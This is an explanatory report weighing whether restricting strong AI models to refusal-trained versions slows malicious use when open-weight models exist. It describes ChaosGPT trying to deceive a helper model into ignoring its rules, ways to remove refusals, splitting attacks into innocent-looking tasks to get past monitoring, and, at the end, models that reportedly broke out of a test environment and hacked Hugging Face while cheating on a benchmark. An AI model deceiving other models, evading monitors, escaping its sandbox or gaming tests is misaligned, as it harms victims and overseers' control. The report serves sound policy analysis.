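# Does offering only aligned AI models slow malicious use when unaligned open models already exist?

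## Where the question comes from and what it asks

Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Some people conclude that offering strong models only in this form would make it harder to build a harmful AI system. Others reply that models without such refusals are already free to download, so holding back the next one changes little. This is part of a wider debate over whether developers should publish their models' weights (also called parameters), the learned numbers that make a model work. Here, "restriction" means that the developer keeps the weights private and lets the public use the model only in a form that refuses harmful work.

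### ChaosGPT

On 30 March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the software company Significant Gravitas, released Auto-GPT, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. The free program gives a goal to one of OpenAI's language models and lets the model work towards it with little human help. The Quint reported that a video posted on 5 April showed a modified copy named ChaosGPT with five objectives: to wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, control people by manipulating them, and live for ever. The anonymous user switched on "continuous mode", in which the program runs without a person approving each step.

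ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then looked for followers on Twitter. Auto-GPT can start copies of a model as helpers, and ChaosGPT started one, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to do more research on deadly weapons. The helper refused and replied that it was focused only on peace, according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*. ChaosGPT generated a plan to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. When this failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself. Futurism described the same exchange, but its article also cites Vice, and both accounts are based on the same video.

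GPT-3.5 refused to research weapons when it ran as a helper. But The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reported that the main program also ran on GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's official service, and that program planned the end of humanity without refusing. The user had given the main program the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", which may explain the difference, but none of these reports tested that.

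The project achieved little. When Vice first wrote about it, it had produced two tweets on an account with 19 followers. A week later the account had about 2,600 followers and fewer than a hundred likes per tweet, according to Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'*. By then the program's output included an acknowledgment that destroying humanity might take power and resources it did not have. The helper's refusal had little to do with this failure, since ChaosGPT lost only some web research that it could do without help. The project failed because GPT-3.5 with a browser and a Twitter account could not do much.

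### How an agent works, and where a refusal interrupts it

Auto-GPT was an early example of what people now call an agent. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers, describe such systems in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*: a program calls a language model repeatedly, for a variety of cognitive tasks, in pursuit of a goal written in ordinary language. A single pass through the loop goes roughly like this:

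1. Plan. The program sends the model a text containing the goals, the available commands and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a proposed next step. ChaosGPT's output came under the headings "thoughts", "reasoning", "plan" and "criticism".
2. Act. The program carries out the step. ChaosGPT could browse the web, read and write files, run code and send messages to other GPT agents.
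3. Check. The program feeds the result back to the model, which judges whether the subtask is finished and what should come next.

Then the loop starts again. The program around the model (often called a wrapper or scaffold) is ordinary code with no expertise of its own, so the model makes any judgements the project needs, such as which weapon to look up or how to word a message. When the model refuses, the program has no next step to carry out, so a property of the model can interrupt a project whose owner controls everything else.

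How much refusals disrupt an agent depends on how consistent they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project needs 50 steps whose harmful purpose is plain, and that the model refuses each request with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all 50 steps without a refusal is 0.95^50, or about 8%. But if the program can make each request up to three times, a step fails only when all three attempts are refused, which has a probability of 0.05^3, and the chance of finishing all 50 steps rises above 99%. Inconsistent refusals therefore barely slow an agent down. To stop one, a model has to refuse the same request nearly every time, however the program words it.

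Many steps also look innocent on their own. A schoolchild doing homework might search for the most powerful bomb ever built, and a model given only that step has no reason to decline.

Controlling the wrapper isn't a comparable option, because anyone can get one. Auto-GPT was free in 2023, and so is OpenClaw, the current framework that *Agents of Chaos* examines. OpenClaw connects language models to lasting memory, tools, scheduling and messaging channels. Restrictions therefore have to apply to the model if they are to hinder anyone.

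### Aligned with whom?

In ordinary usage, "aligned" can describe either a value-aligned model or an instruction-following one, and the argument for restriction works only for the first. A value-aligned model, as this report uses the term, acts on certain values, so it refuses a harmful task even when its user wants the task done. An instruction-following model does what its user intends, whatever the purpose, so the better it follows instructions, the more useful it is to a malicious user.

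*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines a system as aligned to the extent that it acts as its developer intended. By this definition, a more aligned chatbot is more likely to reject misuse, provided that its developer wants it to. The paper also describes the "bad principal problem", in which better alignment makes harm easier because the principal, meaning whoever the system is aligned with, wants to do harm.

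Their example is an early version of GPT-4. OpenAI trained the model in two rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a model towards the answers that people rate highly. The first round made it as helpful as possible, and the second made it harmless. A tester, Labenz, tried the version that had gone through only the first round and found that it did its best to satisfy any request at all. When Labenz played an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow the field down, the model proposed assassinating its leaders, with names and reasons. Guest and colleagues observe that this version was in some sense more aligned than the GPT-4 that OpenAI released, and more dangerous in the wrong hands. (They add that nobody suggests OpenAI meant to release it.)

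Other writers have applied the point to much stronger systems. In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, Friederich (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level ability) would create catastrophic risks even if it always tried to do what its operators wanted. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), the cognitive scientist Seth Herd describes a possible future in which systems that obey their owners multiply until a disaster occurs.

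There is also a safety argument for making models obedient. In a later look back at his 2023 post on agents, Herd says the biggest advantage of language-model agents is that developers train the underlying models to follow instructions as intended, because an operator can correct a system that takes orders. That protects against a system pursuing goals nobody gave it, but not against an operator who wants to cause harm.

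Commercial models fall between the two types. They follow the user on nearly everything but refuse in certain areas, such as illegal or hateful content. Judging how well those refusals hold up requires evidence beyond the label "aligned".

### Three ways to get a model that does not refuse

How far a developer can control misuse of a model depends largely on who holds its weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, calls weights "widely available" when the public can download them from the internet. It lists Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that have released such models, though not always their most advanced ones. Anyone can run and alter these open-weight models. A closed model is reachable only through its developer's service, where the developer can watch how people use it and shut down accounts. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that draws up guidance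 for developers, treats openness as a spectrum. It notes that many open models run on fairly inexpensive hardware that users control, where there may be no direct way to monitor misuse.

A malicious user can get unaligned behaviour from a model by three routes, and restriction affects each of them differently.

The developer may never have trained the model to refuse. *Unaligned Models*, a chapter of Prem AI's online handbook, gives the example of Falcon 180B, an open-weight model released later in 2023 without any training against harmful output. Prem AI reports that it outperformed GPT-3.5, the model that had refused ChaosGPT a few months before. The comparison covers general language tasks, which are weak evidence of how well a model works as an agent, but it shows how soon a free substitute can appear. A company that restricts its own model doesn't stop another company from releasing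 one like this.

Someone can also remove the refusals from an open-weight model. The makers of WizardLM Uncensored took the training data for an existing model, WizardLM, filtered out the examples that taught it to refuse, and fine-tuned a model (gave it a short further round of training) on the rest. Many such altered models now circulate. Stanford HAI's *Can foundation models be safe when adversaries can customize them?* says more generally that users who can modify a model can potentially remove its safeguards. Withholding the weights has its most direct effect here, because people who never receive them cannot retrain them. However, some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through their service, which gives back part of that access.

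The last route is a jailbreak, which means talking a closed model out of refusing with a false story, an assigned role or an order to disregard its rules. ChaosGPT tried this clumsily on its helper and failed. The role that ChaosGPT's user gave the planner may have been a successful jailbreak. Restriction leaves this route open, but the conversation happens on the developer's machines, so the developer has some chance of noticing it, closing the account and training the next version to resist.

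In this report, an "unaligned model" is one that never learned to refuse or one whose refusals somebody removed. A jailbroken model still counts as aligned, though its alignment failed on that occasion. Outsiders can't always tell which kind of model a criminal service uses. Prem AI describes two chatbots sold for fraud and malware, WormGPT and FraudGPT. A post on a cybercrime forum traced WormGPT to GPT-J, a small open-weight model with six billion parameters. The technical basis of FraudGPT, which cost around $200 a month, remained unknown.

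### The forum discussion of 2023

The worry behind the argument for restriction appeared in online discussion within days of ChaosGPT. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, posted in April 2023, Herd called the program "too stupid to get very far" but added that it would get smarter with every improvement to the language model and the wrapper around it. He wrote that anyone could start such an agent, whether to manage their social media or to try to destroy humanity. He thought defence was harder than attack, so he expected that it would become untenable to hold off hostile agents indefinitely and that the world would end up needing very strong global monitoring. He noted that he had written the post in haste and was unsure of its predictions. Looking back later, he found that progress had been slower than he expected, partly because models needed special training to reason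 well step by step and partly because agents struggled to read web pages until they could process them as images.

Open models were small at the time. StableLM, which Stability AI released that same month, had versions with three and seven billion parameters. One commenter in the forum discussion estimated that academic, amateur and open-source models reached at most roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, and expected that limit to rise. The commenter thought some of these models would certainly be released without refusals, but that none was remotely capable of ending civilisation. To the commenter, the important question was whether an agent built on a small, well-tuned model could become dangerous, or whether that would take a model on the scale of GPT-4. The commenter had read that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to make and could not see why anyone who had spent so much would give the result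 away. The commenter therefore suspected that open models as capable as GPT-4 would not arrive that year or perhaps the next, but they arrived sooner than that.

Neither writer made the full argument now in dispute. Herd saw that the threat would grow with the models, but his post proposed surveillance as the remedy, not that developers offer only models that refuse. The commenter saw that unaligned open models were coming and that their size mattered, and treated the cost of training as a barrier that would last for a while without any policy. People who argue for restriction combine Herd's point about the growing threat with the commenter's point about the gap between open and closed models. They also claim that developers can deliberately preserve that gap and that the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks.

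### What is in dispute

The disagreement comes down to three questions.

1. Does restriction hinder malicious projects at all?
2. Do the open models already released cancel the effect?
3. How long would restriction have to last to be of use?

Answering the question about hindrance requires comparing two situations. In the first, a malicious group can reach a strong model only through a service that refuses harmful requests and keeps records. In the second, the same group has the model's weights on its own computers. If jailbreaks are easy and reliable, the two situations hardly differ. If the service keeps refusing despite jailbreak attempts, the group must find another model or do the work itself.

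The second question is whether another model is available. Analysts of open releases use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. If a free model can already do a task, withholding another that does it equally well prevents almost no harm. That reasoning does not apply to tasks that only the newest closed models can do. Both sides can therefore be right about different capabilities, and much depends on the lag between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model reaching it.

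The last question arises because restriction only delays open access to a capability unless every capable developer takes part. A delay is valuable if people use it, for instance to repair vulnerable software before attackers have tools that find the flaws. The time they need for this is the defence time. A lag of a few months could be long enough for some threats but not others, and both the lag and the defence time may change as models grow stronger.

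## The case that restriction slows malicious projects

Suppose someone wants an agent to carry out a long and harmful project, such as breaking into a company's network and staying there for weeks. The argument that restriction gets in this person's way has five premises:

1. A long project needs a capable model, because one bad mistake along the way can sink it.
2. The most capable models are closed.
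3. A closed, value-aligned model refuses some of the requests, and its developer can watch the others and shut the account.
4. The models that remain, open-weight ones without refusals, are weaker.
5. Many would-be offenders have little skill and use whatever is easiest to reach, so a modest obstacle stops a good number of them.

Supporters of restriction only need to show that, even if misuse remains possible, malicious projects take longer or fail more often than they would if anyone could download the strongest models and strip out the refusals.

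Rankings support the claim that closed models lead. In October 2026 the top eight models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were all closed, and open ones trailed by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 and which was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI found it about as good overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. Even a gap of a few months may matter, because small differences between models can grow large over a long project.

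### Fifty steps

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposes a simple model of how agents fail on long tasks, in which an agent has the same chance of failing for every minute a human would need to do the task. Success then falls exponentially with task length, so doubling the length squares the chance of finishing. The model fits data from METR, a research organisation, about as well as METR's own curve. METR had given agents 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and measured each task's length by the time a human needs for it. Ord suggests that success falls this way because a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

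If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. An agent has even odds of finishing a task that is ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps long.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all 50 steps succeed | Project length with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 13 or 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

Models that score 95% and 99% on a test of single steps look similar, but the better one is nearly eight times as likely to finish a 50-step task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues more generally that once a model is fairly accurate, a small gain per step can greatly lengthen the tasks it can complete.

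The 95% row also applies to the earlier example of a model that refuses 5% of requests, since a refusal stops a step just as a mistake does. Some invented numbers show how the argument for restriction combines the two handicaps. Suppose the strongest model gets 99% of steps right, and the best open model gets 95% right and never refuses.

- If the strongest model's developer publishes the weights and somebody removes the refusals, a malicious group has a 61% chance of completing its project.
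- If the developer keeps the model closed and it refuses 5% of the steps, each step goes through about 94% of the time, and the group's chance is about 5%.
- If the group uses the weaker open model instead, its chance is 8%.

Restriction cuts the group's best chance of success from 61% to 8%, but that result depends heavily on the size of the gap between the two models. If the open model gets 98.5% of steps right, the group has a 47% chance of success with it, so restriction lowers its chance much less.

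Ord's half-lives give a rough estimate of how much a lag lowers a model's chance of finishing a task. In METR's data up to early 2025, the length of task that the best agents could finish half the time doubled about every seven months. An open model seven months behind would then have half the half-life, so it would have a 25% chance of finishing a task that the leading model has a 50% chance of finishing. On a task three times as long, the leading model's chance would be 12.5% and the open model's 1.6%. A lag therefore reduces the chance of success by a larger factor when the project is longer, and also when progress is faster, because the same number of months then covers more doublings.

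Real agents do not fail at a perfectly steady rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* notes that accuracy per step changes over a long task and that models may correct their own mistakes. Ord later concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on, which would make a weaker model's disadvantage on very long projects smaller than the table implies. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that METR's curve can't settle whether failure rates decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, produces the same curve. A better model still finishes more long tasks in either case, so the argument holds in direction, but the 8% is not a forecast.

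### Trying again

An 8% chance of success per attempt offers little protection if the group can try repeatedly. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.077)^20, or about 80%. The group needs 13 attempts on average, which may take little effort when each one is a program running unattended.

This calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. But a refusal usually depends on what the request says, which may be the same each time. If the 5% figure arises because the model always refuses one kind of request in twenty and never refuses the rest, about 8% of 50-step plans would contain no forbidden request and would succeed every time. The other 92% would always fail. The chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts would then be 8%, compared with 80% if attempts were independent, even though the average refusal rate is the same.

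Actual models probably fall somewhere between. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's repeated runs, in which all of an agent's runs at a task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Those runs measured success at tasks, not refusals, so they are most relevant to the group that falls back on a weaker model. Repeating a task that the model can't do helps that group less than the simple sum suggests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested refusals by giving 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, varying only the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is). It reported inconsistent refusals, so repetition alone can sometimes get an answer. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for the large closed models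 that the argument is about.

A group can also change its requests between attempts. The essay *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) describes how attackers in one espionage campaign broke their work into small, innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm. If only 10 of the 50 steps look harmful, a 5% refusal rate lets 60% of attempts through instead of 8%. The essay adds that an unaligned model could direct the project and assign tasks to aligned ones.

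According to the same essay, though, the model that directs a project may need to see most of it, which gives a value-aligned model a better chance of recognising the purpose. A group that wants to avoid this has to plan the project itself or use an unaligned open model to plan it. If that model is weaker, restriction still hinders the group in planning, where good judgement matters most.

Repeated attempts also help some projects more than others. Someone testing an attack on a copy of a program can run it a hundred times and see immediately whether it worked. In a laboratory, a person following a model's instructions has to buy materials for each attempt, may not be able to tell a good result from a bad one, and risks attracting attention.

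### What monitoring and account bans add

If a refusal has no consequences, the user can ask again. But on a closed service, each refusal leaves a record the developer can act on. In the 50-step example, a user whose attempts are independent is refused an average of 12 times before completing a run without a refusal.

If the developer closes the user's account after each refusal with probability *b*, and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the user's chance of succeeding before a ban is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*). With *s* at 7.7%, that chance is 45% when *b* is 10% and 14% when *b* is 50%. Without bans, a user who kept trying would eventually succeed.

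Bans lose much of this effect if replacement accounts are easy to get. A user with five accounts has about a 54% chance of finishing a project if the developer reacts to half of all refusals. The money, time and exposure each new account requires therefore matter as much as how quickly the developer notices. OpenAI and Anthropic have made accounts harder to get for the models best at exploiting security flaws, which are available only to organisations that register, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

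Monitoring can also catch malicious requests that the model fails to refuse. *Media Monitor* reports that Anthropic uses automated systems to screen requests for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work. A group that splits its project into innocent-looking requests still sends many of them to one company, where a system that screens across requests may connect them.

A ban's weakness is that it comes late. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recalls the revelation in September 2026 that people had used Claude, a closed model with safeguards, in ways that could support biological-weapons development. Someone who needs a single answer loses little if the account is closed afterwards, but someone running a project for weeks may lose the tool halfway through. Monitoring therefore protects best against the long projects this argument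 began with.

### Offenders with little skill

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made skill central to his worry about misuse in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In passages quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he describes most individual bad actors as "disturbed individuals" and suggests that the unskilled ones might gain the most from AI that makes it easier to kill many people. An expert with a harmful aim can already do much of the work alone, but an unskilled person depends on the model for nearly all of it and can make little progress if the model refuses.

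How much a weak model handicaps its user also depends on the user's skill. Ord noticed that METR's human testers did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and suggested as one possible explanation that people are better at fixing earlier errors. An expert supervising an agent can also fix its errors. If the agent gets 95% of steps right and the expert corrects four in five of its mistakes, 99% of steps end up right, and the chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 8% to 61%. A novice who can't spot the mistakes still has only an 8% chance. Restriction may therefore hinder unskilled people a great deal but experts only a little.

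Strong open models are also harder to run than closed chatbots, which need only an account and a browser. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, needs an enormous amount of computing power to run at a workable level once somebody has removed its safeguards. An impulsive offender may never get one running. ChaosGPT's anonymous user relied on OpenAI's official service, though one stunt is weak evidence about offenders in general.

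Several facts weaken this part of the case. Amodei's essay acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are at least relatively well educated, so a small obstacle may not stop the most determined offenders. One skilled person can also spare many others the inconvenience by altering a model, running it on rented machines and selling access, much as the sellers of WormGPT did. Open models are becoming more convenient even without such help. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026) reported that GLM-5.2's abilities as an agent rivalled those of two leading closed models at roughly half the running cost, and that the barrier to entry for malicious hackers was falling.

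### Who holds the view

Amodei is the most prominent person to defend the argument's account of risk, but he doesn't call for the ban on open-weight models that people often attribute to him. In late July 2026, days after technology companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, Anthropic published a statement in his name. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote, and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

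He described two fears. The greater one is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He considers it irrelevant whether such a government publishes the weights. His lesser fear is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and his argument about it is the core of the case for restriction. He said open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them, and because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

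Amodei nevertheless opposed banning US businesses from using such models, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He instead called for mandatory safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He wanted those tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. His proposal is narrower than restricting all strong models, because developers could presumably still publish any model that passed.

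He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he fears a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If he is right, withholding a model matters more in biology than in fields where defenders can use the same model to repair their systems within days.

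Other closed developers have been less consistent. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a position. A week later, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google had signed the letter, leaving Anthropic the only leading laboratory to decline. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning in August about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* says OpenAI was reportedly still lobbying against open weights despite signing the letter.

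All of these companies sell access to closed models, and critics say they are protecting their business. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warns of regulatory capture, in which safety rules shield the largest companies from competitors. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect US companies from competition but says this has never been his goal. A commercial motive doesn't make the argument wrong, since its claims about models and offenders can be checked, but the motive is a good reason for people outside the companies to do the checking.

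### A bet on keeping the lead

The argument above assumes that closed models stay ahead. According to *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?*, Anthropic and other closed developers are betting that their own aligned models will remain the most powerful in the world, and this "seems like a dubious bet, especially in the long term". If another developer catches up and publishes its model's weights, malicious groups will no longer be at a disadvantage using an open model.

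Amodei replies that governments can help preserve the lead. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling, because he believes Chinese companies can't build more powerful models than American ones without American chips. He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch, and he accepts that it can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier, but he argues that it can't bring them level. He concedes that safety tests would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would join because it also has an interest in preventing people from making biological weapons with AI.

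Each part of this reply is disputed. According to The Decoder, critics say that cutting off chip sales mainly helps China's own chip industry grow, and that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, published in April 2026, Lebovic says he thinks distilled models always fell short until a few months earlier, but no longer always do. His example is the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) still found open models behind in cyber skills that summer, but by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 it had measured earlier.

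A more modest defence of restriction is that even a temporary lead helps if defenders have time to use it. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report that the company gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Writing five months after the model was announced, they acknowledge that comparable models "have now arrived", including GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download.

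## The case that released open models defeat the restriction

Once anyone can download a model like GLM-5.3, withholding the weights of a similar model may look pointless. People who make this objection often run three claims together:

- **Substitution:** a malicious user whom a closed model refuses can switch to an open one.
- **Irreversibility:** nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.
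- **Cost:** restriction burdens defenders more than attackers, because defenders keep to the rules and attackers use whatever works.

Each claim can be true without the others. If only substitution holds, restriction is useless for the tasks that open models can do, but it does little damage. If the cost claim also holds, restriction can leave people less safe than they would be without it. Irreversibility is a reason to be careful with models that nobody has released yet, and is not by itself an argument against restriction.

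### Measuring what a release adds

Researchers usually test substitution by estimating marginal risk, the harm a release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts only deliberate misuse and compares open models with closed ones or with existing technologies such as web search. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but much of that information is already on the internet.

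The paper divides an estimate into six steps. One of its own examples is the use of AI to find flaws in software:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. They could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long used automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks.
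3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, and some companies pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search for flaws with an open model.
5. Ask how easily defenders can adapt. Language models can also make fuzzers more thorough.
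6. State the assumptions. Here the paper assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in this case to be low. Their assumption about the balance between attackers and defenders looks much weaker now that models can build working attacks by themselves.

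They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies had incomplete analyses. Those six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. A lack of such evidence also doesn't show that the added risk is small.

The paper reached a different conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open image models pose a considerable marginal risk here, because people can fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and the resulting models are much easier for beginners than Photoshop. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so the paper considers it generally infeasible to stop them spreading. Withholding a later model of the same kind therefore prevents very little once earlier ones have spread, even though an early release can add a great deal of risk.

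The result also depends on what open release is compared with. Releasing a model openly may add a lot of risk compared with not releasing it, but less compared with offering it through a service whose refusals people can get round. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the service is safe. They add that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits against the risk and covers only known dangers.

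### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI estimated the marginal risk of its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Before then, developers had mostly reported how often their released models refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of what an attacker could do after retraining them.

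The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch. They then gave the larger version of gpt-oss further reinforcement learning:

- To remove refusals, they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
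- For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert material. This included laboratory protocols into which another model, OpenAI's o3, had inserted errors for it to find.
- For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that players solve by breaking into a system or decoding a file to find a hidden piece of text.

They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model. In biology, they also compared them with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and used a version of o3 without refusals as a generous estimate of what someone could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it.

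| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
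| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

Training improved the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. Training hardly helped in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused the test tasks. Most of its failures there came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code in private could perhaps make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

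The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could already do in biology, without substantially advancing it. In both fields, it also fell below the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open models probably exaggerated the risk added by gpt-oss, because the researchers did not retrain those models or give them all the same tools. Equal treatment might have raised their scores. But most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, and the training data included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped with some of the tests.

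The comparison with o3 indicates how capable gpt-oss is, but it is less useful as evidence about substitution. OpenAI can cut off a person who misuses o3, so a slightly weaker open model can still be more useful for a crime.

### Many small releases

A series of open models can be dangerous even if each one passes a marginal-risk test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 2% chance of completing some harmful project with existing tools. Developers then publish ten open models in turn, and each raises the chance by three percentage points. If every developer follows a rule that allows a release to add up to five points to what the best open model already makes possible, all ten releases are allowed and the novice's chance rises to 32%.

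| Models released | Novice's chance | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | – | – |
| 1 | 5% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 3 | 11% | 3 points | 9 points |
| 4 | 14% | 3 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 32% | 3 points | 30 points |

All ten models pass, and the novice ends up sixteen times as likely to succeed. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so the rule never measures the total increase. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could make open models dangerous without any single large jump.

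Developers would catch this if they compared every new model with the tools available on one fixed date and limited the total increase. In this example, the fourth model would be the first to exceed a limit of ten points.

The fourth developer could fairly object that withholding its model prevents only three points of risk, and even less if a competitor publishes something similar a month later. A moving baseline correctly measures the effect of that developer's choice, while a fixed one measures how risk adds up across the whole series of models. But a fixed baseline can limit the total only if the rule binds all the developers. The baseline also has to be updated to measure the old tools against today's defences, because if software companies spend two years repairing their products, both the old tools and the fourth model become less dangerous.

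### No recall

The total in the example never falls after a bad decision, because nobody can withdraw a released model. Kapoor and colleagues explain that a developer can ask websites to stop distributing the weights, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. Meta tried to limit access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, but the weights spread anyway. Some control remains when people rent a ready-made model from a hosting company, because the host knows which model it is running and could help monitor it.

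Restricting new models can't undo past open releases, so people can still substitute those models for any task they can do. But a company that discovers a dangerous ability in its closed model can still block it, which it can't do once a model has been released openly. Tests before an open release would therefore have to find every ability that matters, including those that emerge only when someone connects the model to better tools years later.

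### What refusals cost defenders

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, collected credentials, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The security team wanted to use language models to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

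The team first tried closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the closed models were Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours a job that usually takes days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

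Hugging Face did not know at first which model the intruder had used. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) connected the incident to an evaluation of its own models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the models had broken out of their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The incident supports the cost claim but is not an example of substitution, because no criminal had switched to an open model.

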